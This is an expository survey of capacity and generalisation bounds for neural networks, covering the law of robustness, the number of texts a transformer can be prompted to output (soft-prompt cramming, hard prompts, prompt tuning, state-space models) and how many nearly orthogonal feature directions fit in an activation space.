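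Parameter counting leads to a different dependence on length. For transformers with two blocks, sequence length P, vectors of D coordinates and weights of magnitude at most M, *Learning Theory of Transformers* (2026) proves that

ln N(ε) ≤ (number of weights) · ln(1,224,256 · P⁴ · D²² · M²⁶ / ε).

With P = 1,000, D = 768, M = 1 and ε = 0.01, this comes to about 278 bits per weight. Increasing the sequence length to a million raises it to about 317 bits. Sequence length therefore has much less effect on the bound than the number of weights. For a class with 100 million weights, the entropy bound is nearly 28 billion bits, so an error bound derived from it is informative only with billions of training sequences.

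Sequence length can matter more when the transformer has to learn a distribution over whole sequences. *Transformer-Based Masked Diffusion Models Provably Learn Distributions with Latent Structure* (Wu and Cai, 2026) studies models that start from a fully masked sequence and fill in several tokens at a time. Earlier bounds typically required the number of samples to grow with the number of possible sequences, which is 10^300 for 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 1,000. Wu and Cai show that the number of samples can be polynomial in the sequence length and vocabulary size if a mixture of tree-shaped hidden Markov models approximates the data well.

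### The law of robustness

Smoothness is another way to separate networks that fit noise from those that do not. In *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, Bubeck and Sellke (2021) consider n noisy examples in d dimensions and a class of functions with p parameters of limited size. They prove that, with high probability, any function in the class that fits the data better than the noise level has a Lipschitz constant of at least order √(nd/p), up to logarithmic factors. Fitting the examples with a bounded Lipschitz constant therefore takes about nd parameters, whereas about n are enough if the constant can be large.

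The proof begins with a fixed function f with Lipschitz constant K and random labels of 1 and −1. It assumes isoperimetry, a property of the input distribution that makes every Lipschitz function nearly constant on most inputs. The probability that f differs from its mean by t or more is at most 2·exp(−dt²/(2cK²)), where d is the input dimension and c is a constant. Uniform distributions on high-dimensional spheres have this property, as do suitably scaled normal distributions.

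The mean of f is at least 1 away from either 1 or −1. For one of the two labels, the chance that f takes the right value at a random input is therefore at most about exp(−d/K²), ignoring constants. About half of the n examples have that label, so the chance that f fits them all is at most about exp(−nd/K²). By the union bound, the chance that any of N such functions fits the data is at most

N · exp(−nd/K²).

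This is tiny unless ln N is at least of order nd/K². A class with p bounded parameters has a cover with ln N of order p, up to logarithms, so K must be at least of order √(nd/p). The full proof handles approximate fits by showing that any function with training error below the noise level must correlate with the noise in the labels.

The Inception network that fitted random labels on CIFAR-10 has p = 1,649,402 weights, and its training set has n = 50,000 images of dimension d = 3,072. If isoperimetry held for these images, the law would give a Lipschitz constant of at least about 10 for inputs of length around 1, ignoring constant factors and logarithms. A Lipschitz constant of order 1 would require about 154 million weights.

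The rate is essentially the best possible. On a high-dimensional sphere, random points are almost certainly at least 1 apart, so a sum of bumps, one around each point, can fit any labels with a bounded Lipschitz constant. Storing the n points and their labels takes n(d + 1) parameters. With fewer parameters, projecting the inputs onto p/n dimensions first gives a Lipschitz constant of order √(nd/p).

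The theorem needs noise in the labels, since otherwise the class might contain a smooth function that predicts them perfectly. It also needs a limit on the size of the parameters. To show why, Bubeck and Sellke construct a three-layer network with a special activation and a single adjustable parameter, whose value selects one function from a very large list. The network fits at least three quarters of the random labels with a Lipschitz constant of order d^(3/2), even when n grows exponentially with d. Bubeck, Yuanzhi Li and Dheeraj Nagaraj had earlier conjectured that the law holds for networks with one hidden layer and no limit on the weights, and *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* studies that case.

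Isoperimetry is the hardest assumption to check on real data. Bubeck and Sellke state that under a weaker condition, a Poincaré inequality, their method would give a bound of only n√d/p, which for the Inception network is 1.7 instead of 10. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) drops the assumption. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (2026) treats distributions whose density has a concave logarithm, and cites the October 2026 proof of the Kannan-Lovász-Simonovits conjecture about such distributions. *The Price of Robustness* (2026), which extends the law to classifiers, notes that isoperimetry improves on the standard concentration bound for bounded functions only when the Lipschitz constant is below √(d/c).

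The same argument gives an error bound. For functions with Lipschitz constant K, isoperimetry reduces the usual √(ln N/n) term to K√(ln N/(nd)). Counting parameters can therefore guarantee small error even when p is much larger than n, if the function is smooth and p is well below nd/K². For deep networks, Bubeck and Sellke multiply p by the depth, because a network's sensitivity to its weights can grow exponentially with depth. This factor largely disappears if the product of the layers' spectral norms is at most polynomially large. Distillation doesn't avoid the law, since the size of the original network affects the bound for the smaller one only through a logarithm.

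Bubeck and Sellke compare the law with experiments by Aleksander Madry and colleagues, who trained MNIST classifiers to resist small, deliberately chosen changes to the images. Accuracy on the altered images jumped from about 10% to about 90% at around 200,000 parameters, and reached about 95% at around 3 million. The law predicts between 1 and 10 million parameters if the images have an effective dimension between 15 and 150 instead of the full 784. The classical rule of one parameter per equation predicts on the order of 10,000.

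They call this comparison highly speculative. The experiments measured accuracy on altered test images, whereas the law concerns training error and the Lipschitz constant. The experiments also limited the largest change to any pixel rather than the Euclidean length of the change, and the effective dimension is uncertain by a factor of ten. By the same reasoning, robust ImageNet models would need at least 10 to 100 billion parameters, while the robustly trained networks of 2021 had 100 million to 1 billion.

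The law applies only to networks that fit the data better than the noise level, so stopping training at that level should avoid the need for so many parameters. Bubeck and Sellke cite 2020 experiments by Leslie Rice, Eric Wong and Zico Kolter as confirming that early stopping helps in robust training.

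## How many different texts a language model can be made to output

A language model with fixed weights cannot output more different texts than the number of prompts it can distinguish. In *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* (2026), Meyer and colleagues use this fact to derive an upper bound on the length of text that a prompt of a given size can force the model to write. Other researchers have looked for lower bounds by searching for prompts that make a model reproduce a chosen text.

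### Accessible sequences

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It turns each prompt token into a vector of d numbers and computes a score for every possible next token. Under greedy decoding, it appends the token with the highest score and repeats, so each prompt produces exactly one text. An accessible sequence is a token sequence that some prompt makes the model output under greedy decoding.

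The prompt may be a soft prompt, a sequence of m freely chosen vectors that need not correspond to tokens. Ordinary prompts are a special case, so any upper limit on the number of texts that soft prompts can produce also holds for ordinary prompts.

The formal definition also requires every prompt within ε/2 of the chosen one to produce the same sequence, where ε is the precision of the model's arithmetic. This excludes sequences that would require a prompt specified more finely than the model can represent.

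Apart from this margin, the definition also limits models that sample tokens according to their probabilities. If a sequence has a probability above 50%, each of its tokens has a probability above 50% given the tokens before it, so greedy decoding would also output the sequence. A model that samples therefore outputs any given inaccessible sequence at most half the time.

### Counting the prompts

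If every coordinate of the prompt lies between −r and r, a prompt of m vectors is a point in a cube with dm dimensions and side 2r. For a fixed output length n, each accessible sequence has its own small cube of prompts, with side ε, that all lead to it. These cubes cannot overlap, because greedy decoding gives each prompt only one text. They all fit into the large cube, so there are at most (2r/ε)^(dm) accessible sequences of length n.

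Meyer and colleagues reach the slightly larger number (1 + 2r/ε)^(dm) from the ball bound on packing numbers.

With a vocabulary of V tokens, there are V^n sequences of length n. They can all be accessible only if

n ≤ m · d · ln(1 + 2r/ε) / ln V.

The right-hand side is the critical length. It is proportional to m, so doubling the prompt's length at most doubles the length up to which the model can output every sequence. Beyond the critical length, the share of sequences that are accessible is at most (1 + 2r/ε)^(dm) / V^n, which falls by a factor of V with each additional token. For a vocabulary of 128,000, at most one sequence in 10^51 is accessible ten tokens past the critical length.

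A model can still write texts far longer than this, for example by repeating one word forever, but the number of different texts it can write stops growing.

The limit is an upper bound, so it does not imply that shorter sequences are accessible. For example, a model that ignored its prompt would have just one output. Meyer and colleagues predict that accessibility stays high up to the critical length and then drops, but the bound implies only that accessibility is low beyond that length.

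### About 1,930 tokens per vector

Suppose a prompt vector has 2,048 coordinates of 16 bits each, or 32,768 bits. Specifying one token from a vocabulary of 128,000 takes about 17 bits, so the vector can specify at most about 1,930 arbitrary tokens. Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues make this calculation for Meta's Llama-3.2-1B, a model with about a billion weights, in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (2025). For Llama-3.1-8B, which has 4,096 coordinates per vector, the limit is about 3,860 tokens.

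These figures apply to arbitrary sequences. Natural text is easier to store because the model can predict much of it. If a text carries 4 bits per token beyond what the model predicts, 32,768 bits are enough for 8,192 tokens. The count therefore does not strictly limit the length of accessible natural text, which makes up a tiny fraction of all sequences.

### Storing a text in one vector

Kuratov and colleagues train one vector per text and call this cramming. They freeze the model, place the vector in front of the text and adjust the vector by gradient descent, for up to 5,000 steps, to make every token of the text as probable as possible. The score is the percentage of tokens that the model predicts correctly when given the vector and the true preceding tokens, a procedure called teacher forcing.

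The table gives the longest text for which this score exceeded 99%. The natural texts are books from Project Gutenberg, and the random texts are words drawn from a list of 100,000. All the models are transformers except Mamba, a state-space model, which reads its input into a memory of fixed size.

| Model | Natural text, tokens | Random words, tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 80 | 65 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 160 | 139 |
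| Mamba-1.4B | 512 | 288 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 512 | 316 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1,024 | 460 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,568 | 792 |

Books may have been in the models' training data, so Kuratov and colleagues also tested fan fiction published after October 2024. The results were almost the same, which suggests that the models were not simply recalling memorised books.

The number of bits stored varies less across types of text than the number of tokens does. For Llama-3.1-8B, the vector reduced the bits needed to encode the text by about 4,900 for books and 4,500 for random words. Texts that need fewer bits than a model-specific threshold can be reconstructed exactly, and for texts above it, the vector reduces the bits needed by about the threshold amount. By this measure, the vector stores information equal to 7% of its 65,536 bits. The estimate from the token count is 41%, but that includes words the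 model could have predicted without the vector.

The number of tokens a model can reproduce grows almost in proportion to the number of vectors. Llama-3.2-1B reproduced 512 tokens from one vector and 7,168 from 16, or 448 per vector.

Searches from different starting points found quite different vectors for the same text, and the straight line between two of them always contained points where reconstruction failed. This is one reason capacity falls short of the limit, since the counting argument allows for each text taking up a single small cube. Mezentsev and Oseledets (2025), in *Exploring the Hidden Capacity of LLMs for One-Step Text Generation*, studied a related task in which a model produces hundreds of tokens at once from two learned vectors. They found that the vectors for one text form connected regions.

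### Exact reconstruction

A model can score 99% on a sequence under teacher forcing and still fail to output it under greedy decoding, where it continues from its own output and one early mistake can make everything after it wrong. *Progressive Cramming* (Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues, 2026) found that the remaining errors were concentrated in the first two tokens. In one set of tests, three Llama models scored about 99% under teacher forcing but at most 0.4% under greedy decoding. At 1,568 tokens, vectors for Llama-3.1-8B scored 99.96% under teacher forcing and averaged 40% under greedy decoding.

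The method starts with the first token of the text and searches for a vector that reproduces it. It then adds one token at a time, starting each search from the previous solution, and stops when it cannot reach an exact match within a fixed number of steps. In this way, Llama-3.1-8B reproduced 1,438 tokens on average, with a standard deviation of 380 between texts.

Changing how the search moves through the space of vectors can greatly change the result. When Tarasov and colleagues restricted each search to a subspace of 256 learned directions, the average text length rose from 335 to 957 tokens for SmolLM2-1.7B, a small open model, and from 1,438 to 1,697 for Llama-3.1-8B. A failed search does not prove that no suitable vector exists, so cramming experiments give lower limits on what is accessible.

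Depth matters too, although it does not appear in the counting bound. A vector can have room to encode a text that the network cannot produce from it. Tarasov and colleagues cut models down to their first few layers, briefly retrained them and repeated the test. Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, reproduced 119 tokens with one layer, 180 with two, 304 with four and 625 with eight, compared with 774 for the full model. SmolLM2-1.7B, however, did better with eight layers than with all 24.

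### What a crammed vector does not preserve

A vector from which a model can reproduce a passage may not work as a summary of it. Tarasov and colleagues tested this on multiple-choice questions by placing the crammed vector in front of the original passage. The accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 62% to 41% on HellaSwag, where the model picks the most plausible continuation of a short text, and from 64% to 43% on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. Random guessing gives 25%.

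These figures include only vectors that reproduced their passage exactly under teacher forcing, so reconstruction errors don't explain the loss. On the knowledge test MMLU, accuracy fell almost to zero when the model had to write its own answers. A random vector in the same position did little harm.

To find which layers were responsible for the loss of accuracy, Tarasov and colleagues stopped individual layers from attending to the crammed vector. Blocking only the first several layers restored the original accuracy on HellaSwag but prevented the model from reconstructing the text. Blocking the late layers, which gave the vector most of their attention, changed little. They conclude that the vector steers the model into reciting a text and does not encode the text in a form the model can otherwise use.

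The bound on accessible sequences concerns only how many texts a model can recite. The number of passages the model could answer questions about from the vector alone may be much smaller.

### Predicted and measured slopes

Meyer and colleagues tested the linear growth by checking whether greedy decoding reproduced target texts exactly. They used Pythia, Qwen-2.5, Llama-3.2 and Gemma-3 models with one to five prompt vectors, and tried 20 target texts at each combination of text length and number of vectors. Some targets were passages from books and others were random tokens. For each number of vectors, they fitted a curve to the success rate and recorded the text length at which the curve crossed 50%.

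For Qwen-2.5-1.5B, this length grew almost exactly linearly with the number of vectors (R² was 0.999 for books and 0.995 for random tokens). Books remained accessible at greater lengths than random tokens. For Gemma-3 and Llama-3.2, the success rate did not decrease as cleanly with length, but the length still grew roughly linearly with the number of vectors. Each fit has only five points, and a success rate of 50% measured on 20 texts has a standard error of 11 percentage points.

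The theory predicts a slope of at most d · ln(1 + 2r/ε) / ln V tokens per vector. Meyer and colleagues set ε to 2^(−10), the gap between 1 and the next larger 16-bit number, and estimated r from the models' internal states on random prompts. The table compares this slope with the measurements on books. The second and third columns follow from the constants and ratios in their paper.

| Model | Predicted limit, tokens per vector | Measured, tokens per vector | Ratio | Ratio after best refinement |
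|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 836 | 90 | 9.24 | 6.66 |
| Pythia-410M | 1,100 | 112 | 9.79 | 5.99 |
| Pythia-1B | 2,234 | 288 | 7.77 | 4.56 |
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 1,003 | 71 | 14.1 | 7.92 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 1,630 | 80 | 20.4 | 10.82 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1,975 | 138 | 14.3 | 10.71 |
| Gemma-3-270M | 513 | 45 | 11.52 | 8.79 |

The paper's abstract describes the bound as tight to within a factor of less than 10 across architectures and model sizes. The simple bound achieves this only for the three Pythia models, and the ratio for Qwen-2.5-1.5B is above 20. Even after the best refinement, two of the seven models have ratios above 10.

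The refinement replaces the cube of possible states with a box fitted to the range of each coordinate, and allows some tokens to occupy more of the box than others. To measure these shares, Meyer and colleagues sampled 50 million points in the box and recorded which token the model would output at each. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, a single token took up 81% of the volume. They then multiplied the shares of successive tokens, assuming that each share does not depend on the preceding text, and found the length at which the volume left for a typical sequence is smaller than one small cube.

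The result is an estimate and no longer a proven upper limit, because the shares do depend on context. It also describes typical sequences of random tokens, whereas the measured slopes in the table are for books. Random text has lower slopes, so the ratios would be larger for it. In slides about the paper, Meyer and colleagues plot a slope of 137 tokens per vector for Pythia-1B but don't state the kind of text. The simple bound is about 16 times that slope.

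Part of the gap comes from the precision grid, which is finer than 16-bit numbers allow. For Qwen-2.5-0.5B, the grid has about 633,000 steps per coordinate, while a 16-bit number has at most 65,536 values. Counting 16 bits per coordinate gives 833 tokens per vector instead of 1,003, which lowers the ratio from 14.1 to 11.7. Another part may come from searches that missed suitable vectors. Under the looser 99% criterion, Kuratov and colleagues stored 512 tokens in one vector for Llama-3.2-1B, nearly four times the slope in the table.

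### Prompts made of ordinary tokens

When the prompt must consist of tokens, there are at most (V + 1)^p prompts of up to p tokens, and V^n possible outputs of n tokens. For every output to be accessible, p must therefore be at least about n. An ordinary prompt token can thus specify only about one arbitrary output token, compared with up to about 1,930 for a soft vector.

*On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extends this argument to models that sample their outputs. Suppose prompts are shorter than answers by a constant factor. Then for any chosen probability, if the answers are long enough, there is at least one answer that the model outputs with less than that probability, whatever the prompt.

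They also show that it is NP-complete to decide whether some prompt of limited length makes a given transformer produce a given answer to a question under greedy decoding. A proposed prompt is easy to check, but a method that could always decide quickly whether one exists would also give a quick way to solve every other problem whose solutions are easy to check. This is a worst-case result, so the search may still be easy for a particular model and text. Soft prompts can at least be optimized by gradient descent, as in the cramming experiments.

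### One prompt for many inputs

In prompt tuning, engineers keep the model's weights fixed and train a soft prompt placed before every input. This one prompt has to make the model produce the right output for many inputs. In *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025), Meyer and colleagues show that the number of inputs whose outputs a prompt can determine grows at most linearly with the prompt's length.

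Suppose there are k inputs, each with a target output of ℓ vectors of size at most r, and the prompt has m vectors. Let K be the Lipschitz constant of the map from prompts to outputs. If we cover the possible prompts at tolerance ε/K, the cover has at most (1 + 2Kr/ε)^(dm) members. If some prompt brings all k outputs within ε of their targets, the nearest member of the cover brings them within 2ε. The achievable lists of targets therefore lie in that many balls of radius 2ε. Each ball contains a fraction (2ε/r)^(dkℓ) of all possible target lists, so the achievable fraction is at most

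(1 + 2Kr/ε)^(dm) · (2ε/r)^(dkℓ).

This is tiny once kℓ exceeds m · ln(1 + 2Kr/ε) / ln(r/2ε). With r/ε = 100 and K = 1,000, a prompt of 100 vectors can make at most about 312 output vectors match arbitrary targets. The paper's version has slightly different constants.

Listing the examples in the prompt takes a number of vectors proportional to kℓ, so a trained prompt can be shorter than a plain list by at most a constant factor. However, that factor contains the logarithm of K, and it could be large for a deep transformer, because the known upper bound on K for a single attention layer grows exponentially with the square of the input size.

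A transformer with only one layer is much more limited, however long the prompt. With one attention head, the output at the last token is a weighted average of two vectors. One depends on the prompt and the last token, and the other depends on the input and the last token. If two inputs end in the same token, the prompt contributes the same vector to both, so each output lies on the line between its input's own vector and the shared one. To produce two chosen outputs, the shared vector would have to lie on both the line through the first input's vector and its chosen output and the corresponding line for the second, but two lines in a space of many dimensions almost never meet. This holds when the layer's remaining steps are invertible, as they are if its weights are small enough. Wang and colleagues proved a limit of this kind in 2023, and Meyer and colleagues extended it to several heads.

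### Prompts of any length

The limits so far for longer prompts grow with prompt length, so they don't rule out that a long enough prompt can produce any text. To get a limit that doesn't depend on prompt length, Meyer and colleagues treat a prompt as a probability distribution over vectors. In an attention layer without position information, duplicating every vector leaves each token's weighted average unchanged, so only the proportions of the vectors matter. An extra coordinate between 0 and 1 on each vector can encode its position.

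The distance between two prompts is then the Wasserstein distance W_q, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one prompt's distribution into the other's. It is the q-th root of the average q-th power of the distance moved, where each distance is weighted by the amount of probability that travels it.

We can cover all such distributions in two steps, which follow a 2013 lemma by XuanLong Nguyen. First, cover the ball of possible vectors with N balls of radius ε, and move each vector in the prompt to the nearest centre. This changes the distribution by at most ε and leaves N proportions that add up to 1. Second, round these proportions to multiples of 1/K for a large whole number K. Rounding moves at most N/K of the probability over a distance of at most 2r, so it costs at most ε if K is N · (2r/ε)^q. There are at most (e + eK/N)^N ways to divide K equal units among N centres.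 Every prompt, whatever its length, is therefore within 2ε of one of at most

(e + e(2r/ε)^q)^N distributions, where N ≤ (1 + 2r/ε)^d.

If the model behaves identically on all prompts within each cell of a partition this fine, it can output only finitely many different texts. The number of texts is exponential in N, and N is exponential in d, so the critical length is exponential in d.

The paper's constants are not quite consistent, since the exponent is (1 + 2r/ε)^d in its theorem but (1 + 4r/ε)^d in its corollary on the critical length. The paper assumes cells of radius ε, so the two steps above must use tolerance ε/2. This gives the corollary's exponent and also changes 2r to 4r inside the brackets. The change in the exponent alone multiplies the critical length by about 2^d.

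For a real model, both versions are too large to matter. With d = 768, q = 1 and the paper's values of r and ε for Pythia-160M, the critical length is about 10^3,930 tokens under the theorem and 10^4,160 under the corollary. If the model were so imprecise that ε equalled r, the theorem would still allow about 10^366 tokens. The number of distinguishable distributions grows at least like exp(1/ε^d) as ε shrinks, so the huge size is not just an artefact of a loose count.

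The 2025 paper has a similar limit on prompt tuning for prompts of any length. The limit on the number of examples is roughly (2Kr)^d, which for d = 768 is already about 10^231 when Kr = 1. It therefore cannot explain failures at the context lengths people use, although the abstract presents it as a proof of why models perform worse on long contexts.

### The precision assumption

The limit for prompts of any length also needs a stronger assumption than rounding. Rounding each coordinate removes small differences between vectors, but the number of possible prompts still grows with their length. Precision in the Wasserstein distance also makes the model insensitive to large changes in a small fraction of the prompt, such as replacing one token in a million.

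There is some support for this when the prompt is long enough. If the largest and smallest attention scores in one attention layer differ by at most S, any one of n tokens receives a weight of at most e^S / (e^S + n − 1), which goes to zero as n grows. But if S = 20, one token can still receive half of the weight in a prompt of nearly 500 million tokens. Yu and colleagues also prove that, for a fixed model, questions of equal length that end in the same token get nearly the same answer probabilities when the prompt is much longer than the answer.

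Meyer and colleagues also consider a weaker assumption, that a model cannot distinguish a prompt of length n from one obtained by at most n/p deletions or duplications of tokens, for some constant p. If "cannot distinguish" means that the outputs are identical, this assumption is still far too strong, because it forces all prompts of at least p tokens to produce the same output. If two such prompts are joined end to end, deleting either prompt one token at a time never changes the output, so both must produce the same output as the joined prompt. For the argument to work, the assumption has to mean that the model treats each prompt like one of finitely many representatives, as with rounding.

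### Whether the copying test confirms the limit

Cramming takes too much compute for long prompts, so Meyer and colleagues used a copying task to test the limit for prompts of any length. They fine-tuned pretrained models on random strings of up to 50 tokens, each followed by a separator and the same string. Training stopped when the model copied strings of length 50 perfectly, or after 10,000 steps. On longer strings, accuracy stayed near 100% for a while and then fell abruptly at a length that depended on the model. The researchers take this as a sign that accessible length cannot grow linearly forever.

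The test cannot confirm the limit, because the predicted critical length is a number with hundreds or thousands of digits and the test strings had to fit into the models' context windows. The limit for prompts of fixed length doesn't explain the failure either, because the prompt contains one vector for each token of the string, and each vector can encode hundreds or thousands of tokens.

A simpler explanation is that the models learned to copy strings up to 50 tokens long and did not fully generalise to longer ones. One could check this by training on strings of up to 500 tokens. If the drop then moved to greater lengths, it would reflect training and not a fixed capacity. A failed copy also doesn't show that a string is inaccessible, because another prompt might produce it. Meyer and colleagues leave an empirical evaluation of this theorem for future work.

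### Networks with a fixed-size memory

The argument is stronger for networks that read their input one symbol at a time and keep only a state of fixed size. With exact real numbers, such a recurrent network can simulate any computer program, because a single number can store unlimited digits. In 1998 Wolfgang Maass and Pekka Orponen proved that even a small amount of noise removes this ability if the state is bounded and the noise is of a common type, such as Gaussian. The network can then recognise only sets of strings that a finite-state machine can recognise.

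The result follows from a packing argument. After the network reads a string, noise makes its state a random variable with a smooth probability density on a bounded region. Suppose the network must accept some strings with probability at least 1/2 + ρ and all others with probability at most 1/2 − ρ. If the densities after two strings are less than 4ρ apart in L^1, their acceptance probabilities differ by less than 2ρ. Reading the same further symbols never increases the L^1 distance, so no continuation can make the network accept one string and reject the other. The number of strings the network can distinguish is therefore at most a packing number of the set of densities, which is finite because the densities are uniformly smooth and confined to a bounded region.

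State-space models such as Mamba also read their input into a fixed-size state, which can take only finitely many values at finite precision. To copy every string of a given length, the model must be in a different state after each one, since its output depends only on the state. A model with 2^b states can therefore copy at most 2^b of the V^n strings of length n, and its chance of copying a random one is at most 2^b / V^n. Samy Jelassi and colleagues used a similar argument in 2024 to separate state-space models from transformers. If the state consists of a million 16-bit numbers and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, the model can't reliably copy random strings longer than about 1.03 million tokens.

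A transformer avoids this limit because it keeps separate vectors for every token in its context, so its memory grows with the prompt. A bound for transformers that covers prompts of any length therefore needs the additional assumption about Wasserstein precision, while finite precision is enough for a state-space model.

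## How many nearly orthogonal directions fit in an activation space

A network can use stored information only if later layers can read it, and each unit in the next layer starts by taking a weighted sum of the current layer's activations. Many researchers therefore assume that a layer stores information as directions. Under this assumption, called the linear representation hypothesis, the activation vector is approximately a sum of fixed vectors, one for each feature the network has detected in its input, such as that a text is about tennis or that it is a question. Each vector is scaled by how strongly its feature is present.

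At most d directions in d dimensions can be mutually perpendicular, but a language model seems to need far more than d features. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic studied how small networks get around this limit when they compress a list of features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct it. A layer is in superposition when it represents more features than it has dimensions, so the feature directions cannot all be perpendicular.

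*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) works through the smallest example, which stores two features in one number. Each feature is independently 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and the network stores their difference h. It reads the first feature as max(h, 0) and the second as max(−h, 0). Both readings are right unless both features are active, when they cancel. The expected squared error is 2p², compared with p for storing one feature and always guessing 0 for the other. Storing both is better whenever p is below 1/2, and at p = 0.05 its error is ten times smaller. The ReLU in these readouts is essential, because the best linear readout explains only half the variance of each feature, however rare the features are.

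### The count as a packing number

The overlap of two directions is the inner product of their unit vectors, or the cosine of the angle between them. Unit vectors with overlap c are √(2 − 2c) apart. If we treat a vector and its negative as the same direction, and measure the distance between u and v as the smaller of ‖u − v‖ and ‖u + v‖, then the largest number of directions with all overlaps smaller than δ in magnitude is the packing number at ε = √(2 − 2δ). For δ = 0.1, ε is about 1.34, compared with 1.41 for perpendicular vectors.

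Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, prove that this number can be very large, using random sign patterns like those that gave the Gilbert-Varshamov bound. Choose m vectors whose d coordinates are each 1/√d or −1/√d, by fair coin flips. The overlap of two such vectors is the average of d random signs. By Hoeffding's inequality, it reaches δ in magnitude with probability at most 2·exp(−δ²d/2). There are fewer than m²/2 pairs, so the probability that any pair overlaps by δ or more is below

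m² · exp(−δ²d/2).

This is at most 1 when m = exp(δ²d/4), so some choice of that many vectors has no such pair. With a tenth as many vectors, a random choice succeeds more than 99% of the time.

For δ = 0.1 and d = 4,096, the width of Llama 2 7B, this gives about 28,000 directions. Tripling the width to 12,288, the width of GPT-3, cubes the count to about 2 × 10^13. At d = 768, the formula guarantees only six directions, although 768 perpendicular ones exist. At this tolerance, the random construction gives more directions than there are coordinate axes only above about 3,200 dimensions.

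The Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma also guarantees a number of nearly orthogonal directions. Under the lemma, a linear map can send any k points into about 8·ln(k)/ε² dimensions while changing their squared distances by a factor of at most 1 ± ε. Applied to the origin and the unit vectors along the axes of a much larger space, the map produces nearly perpendicular vectors. *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors* (Luisto, 2025) finds that this guarantees only about 13 vectors in 768 dimensions, even when overlaps of up to about a third are allowed. The guarantee is weak because the lemma has to work for any set of points. Luisto's computer searches suggest that 768 dimensions can hold between 1,000 and 100,000 directions with overlaps below 0.1.

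### Upper bounds on the number of directions

Comparing areas on the sphere gives a very weak upper bound. For 4,096 dimensions, Luisto gets an upper bound of about 10^618 perpendicular directions, but the true maximum is 4,096.

The Welch bound, from 1974, uses the matrix of all overlaps between m unit vectors. Its diagonal entries are 1, so its eigenvalues sum to m. At most d of them are nonzero, so their squares sum to at least m²/d. This is also the sum of the squares of all the entries. Subtracting the diagonal and averaging over the remaining entries shows that

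mean squared overlap ≥ (m − d) / (d(m − 1)).

The largest squared overlap is at least this average. In 4,096 dimensions, at most 6,936 directions can therefore have pairwise overlaps of 0.01 or less. When the tolerance δ exceeds 1/√d, which is about 0.016 here, the Welch bound does not limit the number of directions m.

Rankin's bound, which allows growth of 2^(0.5d) at 60 degrees, covers larger tolerances, with a growth rate of (1 − δ)^(−d/2) at general δ. For any point y on the sphere, consider those of the m vectors whose inner product with y is at least √δ. If we remove the part of each vector that lies along y, any two remainders have an inner product of at most δ − √δ·√δ = 0. At most 2(d − 1) nonzero vectors in d − 1 dimensions can have pairwise inner products of 0 or less. Every point on the sphere therefore has an inner product of at least √δ with at most 2(d − 1) of the m vectors,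 so m is at most 2(d − 1) divided by the fraction of the sphere that has such an inner product with a single vector. For δ = 0.1 and d = 4,096, the limit is about 10^99, compared with the 28,000 directions from random signs.

For small δ, Rankin's exponent is about δd/2, while the random construction's is δ²d/4. A 2003 theorem of Noga Alon closes most of this gap. It shows that a matrix with ones on the diagonal and entries below δ elsewhere has rank at least a constant times log m / (δ² log(1/δ)), provided that δ lies between 1/√m and 1/2. The matrix of overlaps has rank at most d, so log m is at most of order δ² log(1/δ)·d. This matches the random construction up to constants and the factor log(1/δ).

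### Interference limits what a layer can read out

Suppose k features are active, each with strength 1, and a unit reads feature i by taking the inner product of the activation vector with direction i. The result is the value of feature i plus direction i's overlaps with the other active directions. In the worst case these overlaps all have the same sign and add up to nearly kδ.

The random construction needs δ = 0.05 to read every feature to within 1/2 on every input with ten active features. At that δ, it guarantees only 12 directions in 4,096 dimensions and about 2,200 in 12,288, fewer than the number of axes in each case. It needs about 22,000 dimensions to store a million features when ten are active. When 100 are active, it needs 2.2 million, which is more than the one million needed to give each feature its own dimension.

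Garg and colleagues prove that this quadratic growth in k is nearly unavoidable for linear readout. They allow each feature's probe, the vector used to read it, to differ from the direction used to store it. The matrix of inner products between probes and directions still has rank at most d. If d is too small, Alon's theorem implies that every group of about m/(4k) features contains a pair that interfere by more than ε/k, where ε is the allowed error. Turán's theorem on graphs then implies that at least 2k directions interfere with some single probe by more than ε/k. At least k of these errors have the same sign, so activating the corresponding k features together changes the reading by more than ε. The width must therefore be at least of order (k²/log k)·log(m/k), while the construction uses a width of order k² log m. A similar lower bound holds when units only have to detect whether each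 feature is active.

Typical inputs are easier, because errors of random sign partly cancel. *The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the interference for such inputs as of order √(k/d). With k = 100 active features in d = 4,096 dimensions, its standard deviation is about 0.16, so a threshold of 1/2 is 3.2 standard deviations away. Among m = 1 million features, about 690 inactive ones would still appear active, compared with the 100 that are. Making even one such error unlikely takes about 8k·ln m dimensions, or 11,000 here.

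An activation vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers holds 65,536 bits, far more than the roughly 1,470 needed to specify which 100 of a million features are active. Compressed sensing, a set of methods for recovering sparse signals, can exactly reconstruct every input with k of m features active from a width of order k·log(m/k). It searches for the feature values that fit the activations and have the smallest sum of absolute values, which takes much more computation than one weighted sum per feature.

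Simulations of toy models in *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) also show a critical width that grows linearly with the number of active features, up to a logarithmic factor. Below this width, the loss depends only weakly on width. Above it, the loss falls in inverse proportion to width and grows roughly with the square of the number of active features.

### Computing with features costs more than storing them

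Networks also have to combine features, for example to detect that a text mentions both tennis and England. Li and colleagues study a layer that stores m features as random directions and computes the AND of every pair, using one threshold unit per pair. For a million features with ten active, their first-order formulas give a critical width between about 1,400 and 2,600. The width is higher when the expected number of wrong outputs must be close to zero than when every output has to be right with high probability, because the pairs share features and a rare bad draw can cause many errors at once. Choosing the threshold well also lowers the width.

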